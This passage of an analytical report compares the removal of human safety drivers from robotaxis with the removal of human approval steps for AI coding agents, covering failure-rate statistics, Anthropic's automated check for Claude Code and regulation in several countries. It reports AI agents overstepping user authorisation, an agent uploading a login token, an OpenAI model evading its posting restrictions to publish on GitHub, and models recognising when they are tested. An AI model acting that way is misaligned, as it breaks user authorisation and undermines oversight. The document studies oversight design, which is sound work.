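Prior evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. Zhao and colleagues provide a cautious way to calculate by how much. The assessor states how confident they are, before road testing, that the system meets an ambitious target. The method then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. If no failures occur in n trials, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is at least

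θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where ε is the target failure rate and θ is the initial confidence that the system meets it. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. About 69 million miles without a death would then be enough for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human, compared with 275 million under the rule of three.

The same formula works for an agent. Someone who starts out 90% sure that it causes harm at most once in a million actions needs about 7,500 actions without harm to reach 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. If they start out only 50% sure, they need nearly 30,000, so their initial confidence barely reduces the number required.

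The assessor has to justify that initial confidence, though. Zhao and colleagues think it could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, if the system doesn't depend on machine learning and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. The nearest equivalent for a coding agent is a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the agent from reaching anything important. Engineers can check a sandbox's restrictions without predicting what the model inside will do. Auto mode's check is itself an AI model, so it can't provide the same kind of assurance. But a sandbox without network access is little use for a job that needs the network, and Anthropic found that each new ability took extra work to set up.

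Salako and Muhammad also cite work by Bishop and colleagues on releasing automated vehicles in stages. Under this approach, a company exposes few people to the risk at first and expands as its clean record grows. Waymo's expansion in Phoenix fits this approach, with driverless mileage rising from 74,000 miles in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024. Anthropic also released auto mode in stages. But a staged release produces evidence only if somebody counts the harmful actions at each stage.

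### Fifty-two mistakes by a coding agent

Anthropic tested auto mode's check on 52 real actions in which Claude Code went beyond what its user had authorised. The check missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 overstepping actions, about nine of which the check missed, so the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for the rate of wrongly blocked actions is only about 0.3% to 0.5%. Anthropic therefore knows much more precisely how often auto mode wrongly blocks an action than how often it lets an overstepping one through.

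The check has two stages. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overstepping actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. The second stage reviews whatever the first has blocked. It cut the share of ordinary actions blocked to 0.4%, but it also released some overstepping actions, which raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic had a reason to accept this, because an agent that kept stopping over harmless commands might drive users back to bypass mode. The 17% is therefore partly the result of choosing fewer interruptions, and the software could miss fewer overstepping actions if it interrupted users more often.

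In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the check's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. These misses share a cause, so they aren't independent. A user who often gives vague instructions could face a miss rate well above 17%.

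Users also can't tell from the miss rate alone how often they will suffer harm, because that depends on how often the agent oversteps. If it oversteps once in 1,000 actions and the check misses 17% of oversteps, about one action in 5,900 is an overstep that gets through. At a miss rate of 30%, it is one in 3,300. If the agent oversteps only once in 100,000 actions, even a 30% miss rate gives one in 333,000. Anthropic published the miss rate without the overstepping rate, so customers can't do this calculation themselves.

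Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, but that rate doesn't measure how often agents propose dangerous actions. Suppose an agent asks permission 1,000 times and its user accepts 930. All 930 actions may have been safe, and the user may have refused the other 70 because they wanted the work done differently. Or 20 of the 930 may have been dangerous. The acceptance rate is 93% in both cases because it only records users' decisions.

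### Failures that the human prevents

When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, no one can see whether the car would have crashed, so companies testing cars with drivers often count takeovers. Zhao and colleagues argue that this count is a poor measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over because they are nervous or the ride is uncomfortable, and sometimes neither the driver nor the car notices a danger and they avoid a crash only by luck. Drivers may also become slower to intervene as the car improves. A company can also reduce the count by encouraging its drivers to wait longer.

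A better approach is to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention. Salako and Muhammad describe this for a safety monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. If the monitor does nothing, engineers can watch what happens next and decide whether it should have acted. If it brakes, they have to simulate the journey without the braking, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that the braking was necessary. They may also need to predict how other drivers would have reacted, and the result is only as reliable as those predictions. Wayve's claim that its software would have coped with the van doors in London could be tested this way.

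The engineers also need to record what kind of failure occurred. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a monitor makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two by intervening needlessly and two by missing a danger. A log that records only "four failures" does not distinguish this monitor from one that missed four dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors using such a log can be too optimistic even when they try to make cautious assumptions.

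Reconstruction should often be easier for software. When a programmer refuses a command, the company can run it on a copy of the project to see whether it would have done damage. It could do the same with a sample of accepted commands to find dangers that the programmer missed. This works less well for an email to a customer, because the copy can't show how the customer would react.

Removing the safety driver doesn't fully show how a car performs without human help, because remote assistants may still be preventing failures. Waymo has refused to say how often these assistants change what a car does.

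### Failures that belong to an old version

A company that updates its software may lose the benefit of its earlier tests. Zhao and colleagues calculated this loss for a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death before a major update. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no more miles to reach the same conclusion about it. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million more, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

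The last figure is oddly higher than what the old version needed from the start. The old version began with strong evidence that its engineers had met their target. For the new one, the assessor has only an 80% belief that the update did no damage, and the method makes the least favourable assumptions about the other 20%. The assessor might do better to examine the new version from scratch. A record of steady improvement isn't enough either, since a bad update can follow a series of good ones.

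Waymo says it combines software versions in its crash analysis because splitting the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions. That is a sensible way to measure the whole programme's effect, but it could hide a bad release for some time.

Anthropic's miss rate has the same limitation. It applied to a check running on a model called Sonnet 4.6, and could change if the company changed that model, its instructions or the agent it was checking. Agent makers have an advantage over car companies. They can save the overstepping actions they have found and run each new check on all of them before release, and customers will produce 30,000 new actions almost immediately. But they can't speed up the discovery of slow harms, such as a security hole that an attacker finds a year later.

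### Counts without a total

Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars but couldn't calculate a crash rate, because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies publish little or none, so outsiders can compare only Waymo with human drivers. The president of IIHS says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the data aren't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion.

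The total also has to use the right unit. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo points out that a robotaxi fleet counts each of its crashed cars, so the fleet should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would overstate the fleet's crash rate relative to human drivers by about 70%.

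There is no agreed unit for measuring how often software agents cause incidents. A thousand file reads are much less risky than a thousand deletions, so counting incidents per action can make an agent look safer just because it reads a lot. Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents, including one in which an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. The examples help explain what goes wrong, but the company hasn't published the number of incidents or actions. Calculating a rate would require both, preferably with separate totals for actions that users can't undo.

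### Behaviour in tests and in use

Unlike a car's brakes, a language model may behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance. This doesn't prove that models behave worse in real use, but it does make 30,000 clean actions in an obvious test weaker evidence than the same number in ordinary work.

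Anthropic's 52 actions avoid some of this problem because they came from real sessions. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to the wrong place, the check missed 5.7%, about a third of its miss rate on the real actions. The two sets contain different kinds of danger, so the difference may have nothing to do with one set being artificial. Still, a company that reported only the artificial test would make the check look safer to customers.

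Tests of how long a task an agent can complete are even less suitable. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is the length of task the model completes half the time. This measures ability, but an agent can fail a task harmlessly, by giving up, or complete it while deleting something it shouldn't have touched. The 50% threshold is also far too low for a safety decision. If a task took 300 independent actions and any error spoiled it, a 50% success rate would correspond to one error in about 430 actions. An agent that made one error in 10,000 actions would complete the same task 97% of the time.

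### Which reviewer should the software beat?

Waymo compares its cars with people as they actually drive. A fair test of an automated check would likewise compare it with how people review agents' actions in practice. Anthropic's experiment with hired testers is a start, but the testers had little to lose by approving a dangerous command.

The 52 real actions can't settle the comparison either. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. Every action in the first group is there because a person caught it, and actions that nobody noticed are missing. The sample therefore can't provide a human miss rate, and the check's true miss rate may be higher than 17% if the unnoticed actions were also harder for software to spot.

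A better experiment would show the same actions to the software and to programmers working on projects they care about. The actions would include both routine commands and realistic overstepping, because real mistakes often look like sensible attempts to solve the problem. The experiment would also record how often the software and the programmers refused safe actions, since a reviewer who refused everything would never miss a danger. With about 220 overstepping actions instead of 52, a miss rate of around 17% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

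The experiment should also test the person and the software together. If programmers catch many of the actions that the software misses, an employer has a good reason to keep them reviewing dangerous commands, even if the software scores better overall. If they miss the same actions, their approval adds little but delay. The results could easily differ between a routine code change and a deletion from a live database, so a company would need results for each kind of action it wanted to exempt from human review.

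## Who may decide that the human can go

Somebody has to judge whether the evidence for removing the human is good enough. On public roads, a regulator may decide before the company acts, or the company may decide and answer to the regulator afterwards. Some laws require a person to stay, so nobody has to make that judgement. A government can combine these approaches, as California does by requiring a permit to remove the driver and also requiring the company to keep remote staff.

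### California's three permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed testing without a driver since 2018, and it adopted much fuller rules on 28 April 2026. A company first needs a permit to test with a safety driver, then a second to test without one, and a third to deploy the vehicle commercially. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the company has to drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 if the vehicle weighs over 10,000 pounds. It also has to prepare a safety case. Under the deployment rules, the company can't deploy the vehicle until the DMV approves its application and issues a permit.

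The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, adds that the earlier rules didn't require companies to drive a set number of miles before moving to the next stage. Under the new rules, truck companies may drive 400,000 of each required 500,000 miles in other states. In June 2026, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, and six had received a permit to test without one. Some of the 36 may never have applied for the second permit, so the gap doesn't show how strict the DMV is.

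A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new rules don't change the commission's requirements, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). Cities have no veto. In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city, citing cars that had blocked traffic for anything from minutes to hours. The commission still let Waymo expand.

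The mileage requirement is far too low to show that a car is safe. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rules out only rates above about 60 per million miles. Human drivers have 1.5 injury crashes per million miles by the insurance institute's figure and 3.8 by Waymo's. Even on Waymo's figure, a car three times as dangerous as a human driver would have a 57% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A safety driver who prevented some of its crashes would raise that chance. The requirement probably screens out companies that have barely tested, but the decision to remove the driver has to rest on the safety case and on the DMV's ability to find its weak points.

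The new rules also no longer require companies to list every "disengagement", in which a test driver takes over or the software stops driving. Instead, companies report total miles, hard braking during testing, takeovers caused by system failures, and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away. Reporting total miles is a clear improvement because it lets outsiders calculate rates.

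But a car that stops, gets advice from a remote assistant and drives on doesn't meet the definition of an immobilization. The reports will therefore show only how often cars need a driver or a recovery crew. Senator Markey asked the companies how often their cars need a person to make a decision, and they refused to say.

### The power to put a person back

Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or require a test driver or other staff to be in the vehicle. In November 2026, it barred driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways, though Waymo said it would continue testing there with people at the wheel, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports. A regulator that can reverse part of a decision can allow more in the first place, because it can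 respond to a mistake without closing the whole service.

California also makes it hard for a company to remove its remaining people. Since July 2026, remote staff who know a vehicle's situation have had to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds whenever the vehicle is on a public road. Remote assistants need a driving licence, which may be foreign, and must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop. A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. Remote drivers of robotaxis have no such limit, although the state limits ordinary taxi drivers to 12 hours in 24.

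### Britain's legal test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes close to writing Koopman's supervisor into law. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel this way safely and legally. A car that needs a safety driver to catch its mistakes therefore fails, but one that occasionally sends a question to a remote worker could still pass.

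The Act requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than average human driving but, like Waymo's own standard of an attentive driver, it is hard to measure.

When nobody in the vehicle is in charge, Britain divides responsibility between the company that vouches for how the vehicle drives and a licensed operator that has to detect and deal with problems during the journey. This makes the operator responsible for human backup once there is no driver.

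The full scheme was not yet in force in late 2026. Until it is, a company can apply for a separate permit to carry passengers, but a service resembling a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority. In London, that authority is Transport for London, which gives the city a veto that San Francisco lacks.

### When the company certifies itself

No US federal agency has to approve the removal of a robotaxi's driver. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate afterwards. The standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes and mirrors, so a company can remove the driver from an ordinary car without asking NHTSA, but it may need an exemption to remove the steering wheel too.

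A company can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year under such an exemption, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Zoox got one on 30 July 2026 for its robotaxi, which has four inward-facing seats and no steering wheel. The exemption lets it charge for rides once it has state and local approval. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) puts Zoox's limit at 2,500 vehicles over two years.

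Tesla took a different route with its two-seat Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It certified that the car meets every applicable standard and began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs on 3 September. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 1,000 cars. The main issue, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), is how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards don't apply to the Cybercab.

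That argument may be reasonable for some standards, since nobody in a Cybercab needs a mirror. Tesla's engineering chief has said the 2,500 limit doesn't apply to the car either. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Reuters he didn't think any reasonable interpretation could make the Cybercab compliant. NHTSA doesn't appear to have announced a conclusion.

Even if NHTSA rules against Tesla, it will be deciding about the car's equipment, and a Cybercab could satisfy every rule about pedals and still drive badly. But the missing pedals make removing human backup harder to reverse. A company with ordinary cars can put its safety drivers back the next day after a bad month.

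NHTSA is working on requirements for how well automated vehicles drive. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Is NHTSA Investigating Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxis?* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND, meant to help develop the first national performance standards. NHTSA has also proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for robotaxis and is reviewing its rules on gear shifting and windscreen defrosting, which could make individual exemptions unnecessary. If it finishes these changes before the performance standards, companies will for a time need less federal permission than they do now, without having to meet a federal standard for how well their vehicles drive.

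States can fill the gap, but not all of them examine how the vehicles drive. A 2025 Texas law requires companies to get state authorisation before they operate without a driver, but the state bases that authorisation mainly on the companies' own written statements about what their vehicles can do.

The best argument for self-certification is that delay also kills people. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, and a regulator that takes years to approve a safer driver bears some responsibility for the crashes that happen in the meantime. This argument assumes that the new driver is safer, which a company has yet to prove when it removes its first safety driver. Waymo's record now supports that assumption for Waymo but not for other companies, and a rule that lets every company certify itself makes no distinction between them.

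### Laws that keep a person

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for every driverless vehicle, but this person doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. When the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself and propose a way to proceed. The technical supervisor then assesses the proposed manoeuvre and can approve it. In Koopman's terms, this person is a decider, and the law requires their approval for this kind of problem.

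German law also requires the vehicle's keeper to insure the technical supervisor against liability, which implies that the supervisor's mistakes can hurt someone. American robotaxi companies deny that their remote assistants' mistakes can do so, although the work can be very similar. Germany requires official approval for the vehicle and its operating area as well as a human supervisor.

Trial guidelines that China's transport ministry issued in December 2023 let fully automated taxis rely on remote safety officers in areas that the city government has approved, but require at least one officer for every three vehicles. Pony.ai's target is 30 vehicles per remote assistant, ten times that limit. Local rules may allow more vehicles, or the company may not count its assistants as safety officers. Either way, the national limit appears to be a weak guide to actual practice.

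A fixed ratio of cars to workers is easy for an inspector to check, but it doesn't measure whether help arrives in time. One worker can easily serve 30 cars that seldom call, but could be overwhelmed by three that call in the same minute. A limit on waiting time, tested with many simultaneous calls, would be closer to what passengers need. However, when the regulator can't see how often cars call, a fixed ratio limits the damage if the company's estimate is wrong.

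### Drivers in heavy trucks

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in every automated truck over 10,000 pounds. Supporters of the bills argued that a truck can do far more damage than a car and that driverless trucks would destroy good jobs. Governor Gavin Newsom, who considered the state's existing oversight sufficient, vetoed both bills.

The 2026 rules opened the state's roads to these trucks, and the dispute moved to court. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed days before Aurora and Kodiak, another developer, received the first permits. Kodiak's permit, dated 13 August, requires a safety driver, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*. Kodiak's chief executive expects automated trucks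 to create jobs and make roads safer.

The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents self-employed truckers, objects that automated trucks have yet to operate safely at scale (Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules*). That is a good reason to introduce the trucks in stages but a poor reason to ban them permanently, since nobody can show safety at scale without running trucks at scale. California's requirement of 500,000 miles per phase is modest, since ten trucks that each drove 500 miles a day would meet it in 100 days.

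The two arguments for keeping a driver call for different laws. If the purpose is safety, the law should specify what evidence would end the requirement. If the purpose is to protect jobs, crash records are irrelevant, and legislators could compare the requirement with other ways of helping drivers. A bill that relies on both arguments will attract more votes, but companies won't know whether they could ever do enough to end the requirement.

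### Robots in homes

No US or European law appears to deal specifically with the teleoperation of humanoid robots. General rules on product safety, workplace safety and privacy still apply, so a company can't ignore it if a robot injures its owner or a worker records a customer's bedroom. But people don't have to pass a test to operate a humanoid remotely in a home, and its maker doesn't need a permit to let software take over from them.

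The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, comes closest. It requires some autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine, stop it remotely or move it to a safe position. This rule could cover a humanoid in a warehouse but might not cover a home robot, since the regulation excludes many household appliances.

A slow robot working in one consenting household endangers far fewer strangers than a car does, so having fewer rules for it makes some sense. That reasoning is weaker for a visitor or a child, who didn't agree to the risk and may not know whether a person or software is moving the robot's arms.

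### What Europe requires of AI systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of software. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

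These are mostly a supervisor's powers. An agent could run without anyone approving its individual actions and still comply if a competent person could follow its work and stop it in time. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This requirement is stricter than any approval step for coding agents, but it applies only to remote biometric identification.

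The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and policing, and the Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that tests a shop's website is outside the list, but the same agent could fall within it if the shop used it to rank job applicants. Even for most of the listed uses, Europe relies on developers to certify their own compliance.

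These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Omnibus took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 14 therefore didn't yet bind anyone in late 2026.

California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone is narrower and more direct. An employer may use AI to assess its staff, but a person must take part in the decision to dismiss someone. The protection depends on whether that person examines the case, as it does when a person approves an agent's commands.

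### Switching off approval needs no permit

No jurisdiction appears to require permission before a company switches off the approval steps in a general software agent. Anthropic gave a week's notice before it began making auto mode the default in Claude Code. To remove the driver from a truck in California, a company needs half a million miles of testing and a permit. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a coding agent rarely threatens anyone's life, but a permit system could account for that by treating a test command differently from a command that controls a chemical plant.

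The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, takes a similar view. Its companion volume on agents concludes that governance lags behind how companies grant and adjust autonomy. The volume also describes guidance from several governments, including a Singaporean framework that asks organisations to require human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. A Chinese framework calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems. Neither framework amounts to a permit for removing human approval.

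Under Bengio and colleagues' tenth principle for managing agents, people can relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". They say developers should base the change on performance data, and organisations using the agent should consider how risky and reversible each action is.

The principle applies the staged removal of safety drivers to software, but leaves out the parts that would make it enforceable. It sets no failure rate or number of actions, and it lets the developer judge when its own agent has performed well enough to be given more freedom. The wording doesn't settle whether Anthropic's auto mode met the principle. Anthropic could argue that it did, because the company tested the automated check and released it gradually. A critic could reply that most users received auto mode by default, whatever they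 were using the agent for.

It would also need protection against manipulation. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A long series of approvals given under those conditions is poor evidence that the agent was reliable.

### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body (a government agency, a charity or a company) issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may run. The developer would give this body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests before deciding.

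A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and surroundings. A developer that gave the agent a tool for changing databases would have to renew the certificate, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor changes. The certificate would accompany the agent's other data, so that other developers and agents could check it before working with the agent.

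The scheme certifies how much the agent involves its user, not whether that amount is safe. A level 4 certificate, for example, wouldn't establish that the person approving consequential actions pays attention. Feng and colleagues make a related point when they conclude that an agent that can earn money alone and one that needs a simple approval to do so carry similar risks.

Claude Code would also be awkward to certify, because its user can move between Manual and auto mode with a few key presses. Either the certificate would have to cover the most permissive setting available, or the user's employer would have to lock the setting. Locking it would, in practice, give the employer as much say over the agent's autonomy as the certifier has.

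### What a staged permit would have to specify

A permit system for agents could follow the structure of California's. Nobody has adopted such a permit, so the table is an inference from the state's rules and the evidence on agents.

| The permit has to specify | Robotaxi in California | Software agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the regulator is approving | Vehicle and driving software | Model, instructions, tools and any automated check |
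| Where it may operate | Roads, speeds and weather | Accounts, files, network addresses and spending limits |
| Evidence needed to advance | Miles and a safety case | Counted actions of each kind, an independent check of a sample, and a safety case |
| Who remains | Remote staff | Someone able to stop the agent and undo its work |
| What the company reports | Crashes, system failures, immobilizations and miles | Harmful actions, near misses and total actions |
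| How the regulator steps in | Smaller fleet or area, or a person back in the car | Fewer tools, or approval restored for some actions |

The evidence would be hardest to collect for irreversible actions, which matter most. Suppose a regulator wanted 30,000 irreversible actions without harm, enough to support a harm rate below one in 10,000. Only 0.8% of actions in Anthropic's sample were irreversible. An agent with the same mix would have to take about 3.75 million actions to reach 30,000 irreversible ones, and a person would have to approve each of those until then. A large developer could reach that total across its customers, but a small one might never do so.

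Updates would also complicate permits. If every new model had to start again with full human approval, developers might keep using an older, less safe one to avoid the delay. But if the old model's permit carried over, the regulator would be relying on tests of a different system. A middle course would be to test the new model on all the known failures and require human approval for its irreversible actions until it had some record of its own.

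The main objection to any such permit is that a general-purpose agent has no fixed operating area. Waymo can list the streets its cars use, but Claude Code can test a program and then draft a letter to a bank, with the same model and many of the same tools. A developer can't test every task that customers will invent, and a permit that named each allowed task would make the agent much less useful.

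But an operating area can be a set of limits rather than a list of tasks. An employer can restrict which files an agent can open, which addresses it can contact and how much it can spend, and an inspector can check those limits without predicting what anyone will ask the agent to do. The limits work well for an agent that can reach only a copy of a database, but poorly for one with access to a company's email, because the same permission lets it send a lunch invitation or a message that gives away a trade secret.

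The objection is therefore strong against a single permit for a general-purpose agent but much weaker against a permit for a particular use, such as paying suppliers or changing hospital records. The employer would need to hold part of the permit because it sets the limits. Britain divides responsibility between the company that vouches for the vehicle and the operator that runs it, which could be a useful model.

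Anyone can still download the code of an open-source agent and delete the approval step without asking its developer, let alone a regulator. Bengio and colleagues describe one such agent, OpenClaw, and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. A bank or hospital could refuse to connect any agent that lacked a permit for the work, which would protect the bank's payments and the hospital's records but not the user's own files.

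## What happens when no human answers, and when humans are brought back

Whoever approves removing a driver needs to know what the car will do when it can't continue and nobody answers. Robotaxi companies rely on the car to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Software agents have no exact equivalent, because an agent that stops halfway through a job can leave things worse than if it had finished or never started.

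### How a driverless car stops

In outline, the car goes through these steps:

1. The software detects that it can't continue. A sensor may have failed, or a request for help may have gone unanswered.
2. It looks for the safest place it can still reach. A car that can see well may drive on to a parking space, while one that is nearly blind may have to stop in its lane.
3. It drives there, turns on its hazard lights and stays put.
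4. It alerts remote staff, who find out what happened and talk to any passengers.
5. It drives on once the problem clears or someone gives it a usable answer. Otherwise, a crew comes to collect it.

Aurora's driverless trucks follow much the same pattern. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026), a truck with a problem pulls over, resumes its trip when it can, and waits for a roadside team if it has something like a burst tyre.

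This ability to stop safely made it conceivable to remove the driver, because it gives people more time to help. A safety driver may have a second or two to brake. Once a car has parked safely, a remote worker can take ten minutes, and the main consequence is that the passenger arrives late. The car still has to detect that something is wrong, so a safe stop doesn't help with errors the software makes with high confidence.

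The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey points out that a company whose cars pull over when they lose contact with remote staff is assuming that the cars can pull over without guidance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years asking SAE to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Without one, a company can describe almost any stop as safe. He thinks a car that waits for advice in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

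Pulling over can also do harm. The Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023) reports that a Cruise car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, stopped, then moved towards the roadside and dragged her about 20 feet. Leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible after a crash, but it was the wrong response here because she was under the car.

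### Stopping, undoing and containing an agent

A coding agent can stop at any time by taking no further actions. Stopping is safe if everything it has done so far can be left as it is. The table gives some ordinary, hypothetical cases in which that may not be true.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | What a stop halfway can leave behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editing files under version control | Yes, by restoring the old version | A program that won't run until someone finishes or reverses the edit |
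| Deleting files | Only with a backup | Some files gone, and others that refer to them |
| Paying a supplier | Only if the bank or supplier returns the money | A paid bill that the accounts still show as unpaid, so the next run pays it again |
| Emailing customers | No, though the company can send a correction | Half the customers told about a new price |
| Changing a shared password | Usually | Programs locked out because they still have the old password |
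| Moving a database to a new format | With a backup, but losing anything entered since | Records in two formats, which some programs can't read |

Databases guard against half-finished work with transactions, which make a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If the agent stops partway, the database discards the whole group. But a transaction can't include a bank transfer or an email to a customer, so an agent that works across several services can't rely on one.

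This affects where an approval step should go. If an agent asks for permission after paying a bill but before recording the payment, an unanswered prompt leaves the accounts wrong. It is safer to ask before starting a group of actions that belong together, and to delay the irreversible action until everything else is ready.

Automatically undoing work also has risks, as pulling over did for Cruise. An agent that restores yesterday's files to fix its own mistake may also erase what a colleague wrote this morning.

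A company can also make some irreversible actions reversible for a while. It can hold outgoing email for ten minutes, move deleted files to a bin for a month, or schedule payments for the next day. The agent can then finish its job while a person can still cancel the result. This delay is probably software's closest equivalent to a roadside stop, although it only helps if somebody checks the result before the time runs out.

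The remaining option is to contain the damage by letting the agent work only on copies, which protects everything else as long as the agent stays within them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it got around its restrictions and published them on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it.

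In this case, the model had given away a useful training method, and the harm was small. If it had given away a customer's medical records, they would have been just as impossible to take back.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights began to fail around noon. Waymo (2026) reports in a filing to the state's utilities commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between then and 11 p.m. The cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops and had little trouble for several hours. But in some cases, a car sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

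At about 5 p.m., these requests rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. At 5:46 p.m., Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about ten minutes later.

The city couldn't easily reach Waymo either. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

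SFCTA also mistakes stops for cars when it writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by 829 cars, some with ordinary causes such as traffic. In over 96% of the stops, the car later drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 63 cases, and some of those cars had already parked out of the way.

Accounts differ on why the cars stopped. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network failed and cut the cars off from their base. Waymo blames slow human replies. Waymo's explanation better fits the fact that so many cars eventually drove on, though some may also have lost their connection.

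Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Smith has seen companies across the industry sort and reassign requests badly when they have more than their staff can handle, and he suspects that happened here. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so a worker who first answered the car at the back of such a line would have achieved nothing.

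### Seventy workers and 600 cars at dark lights

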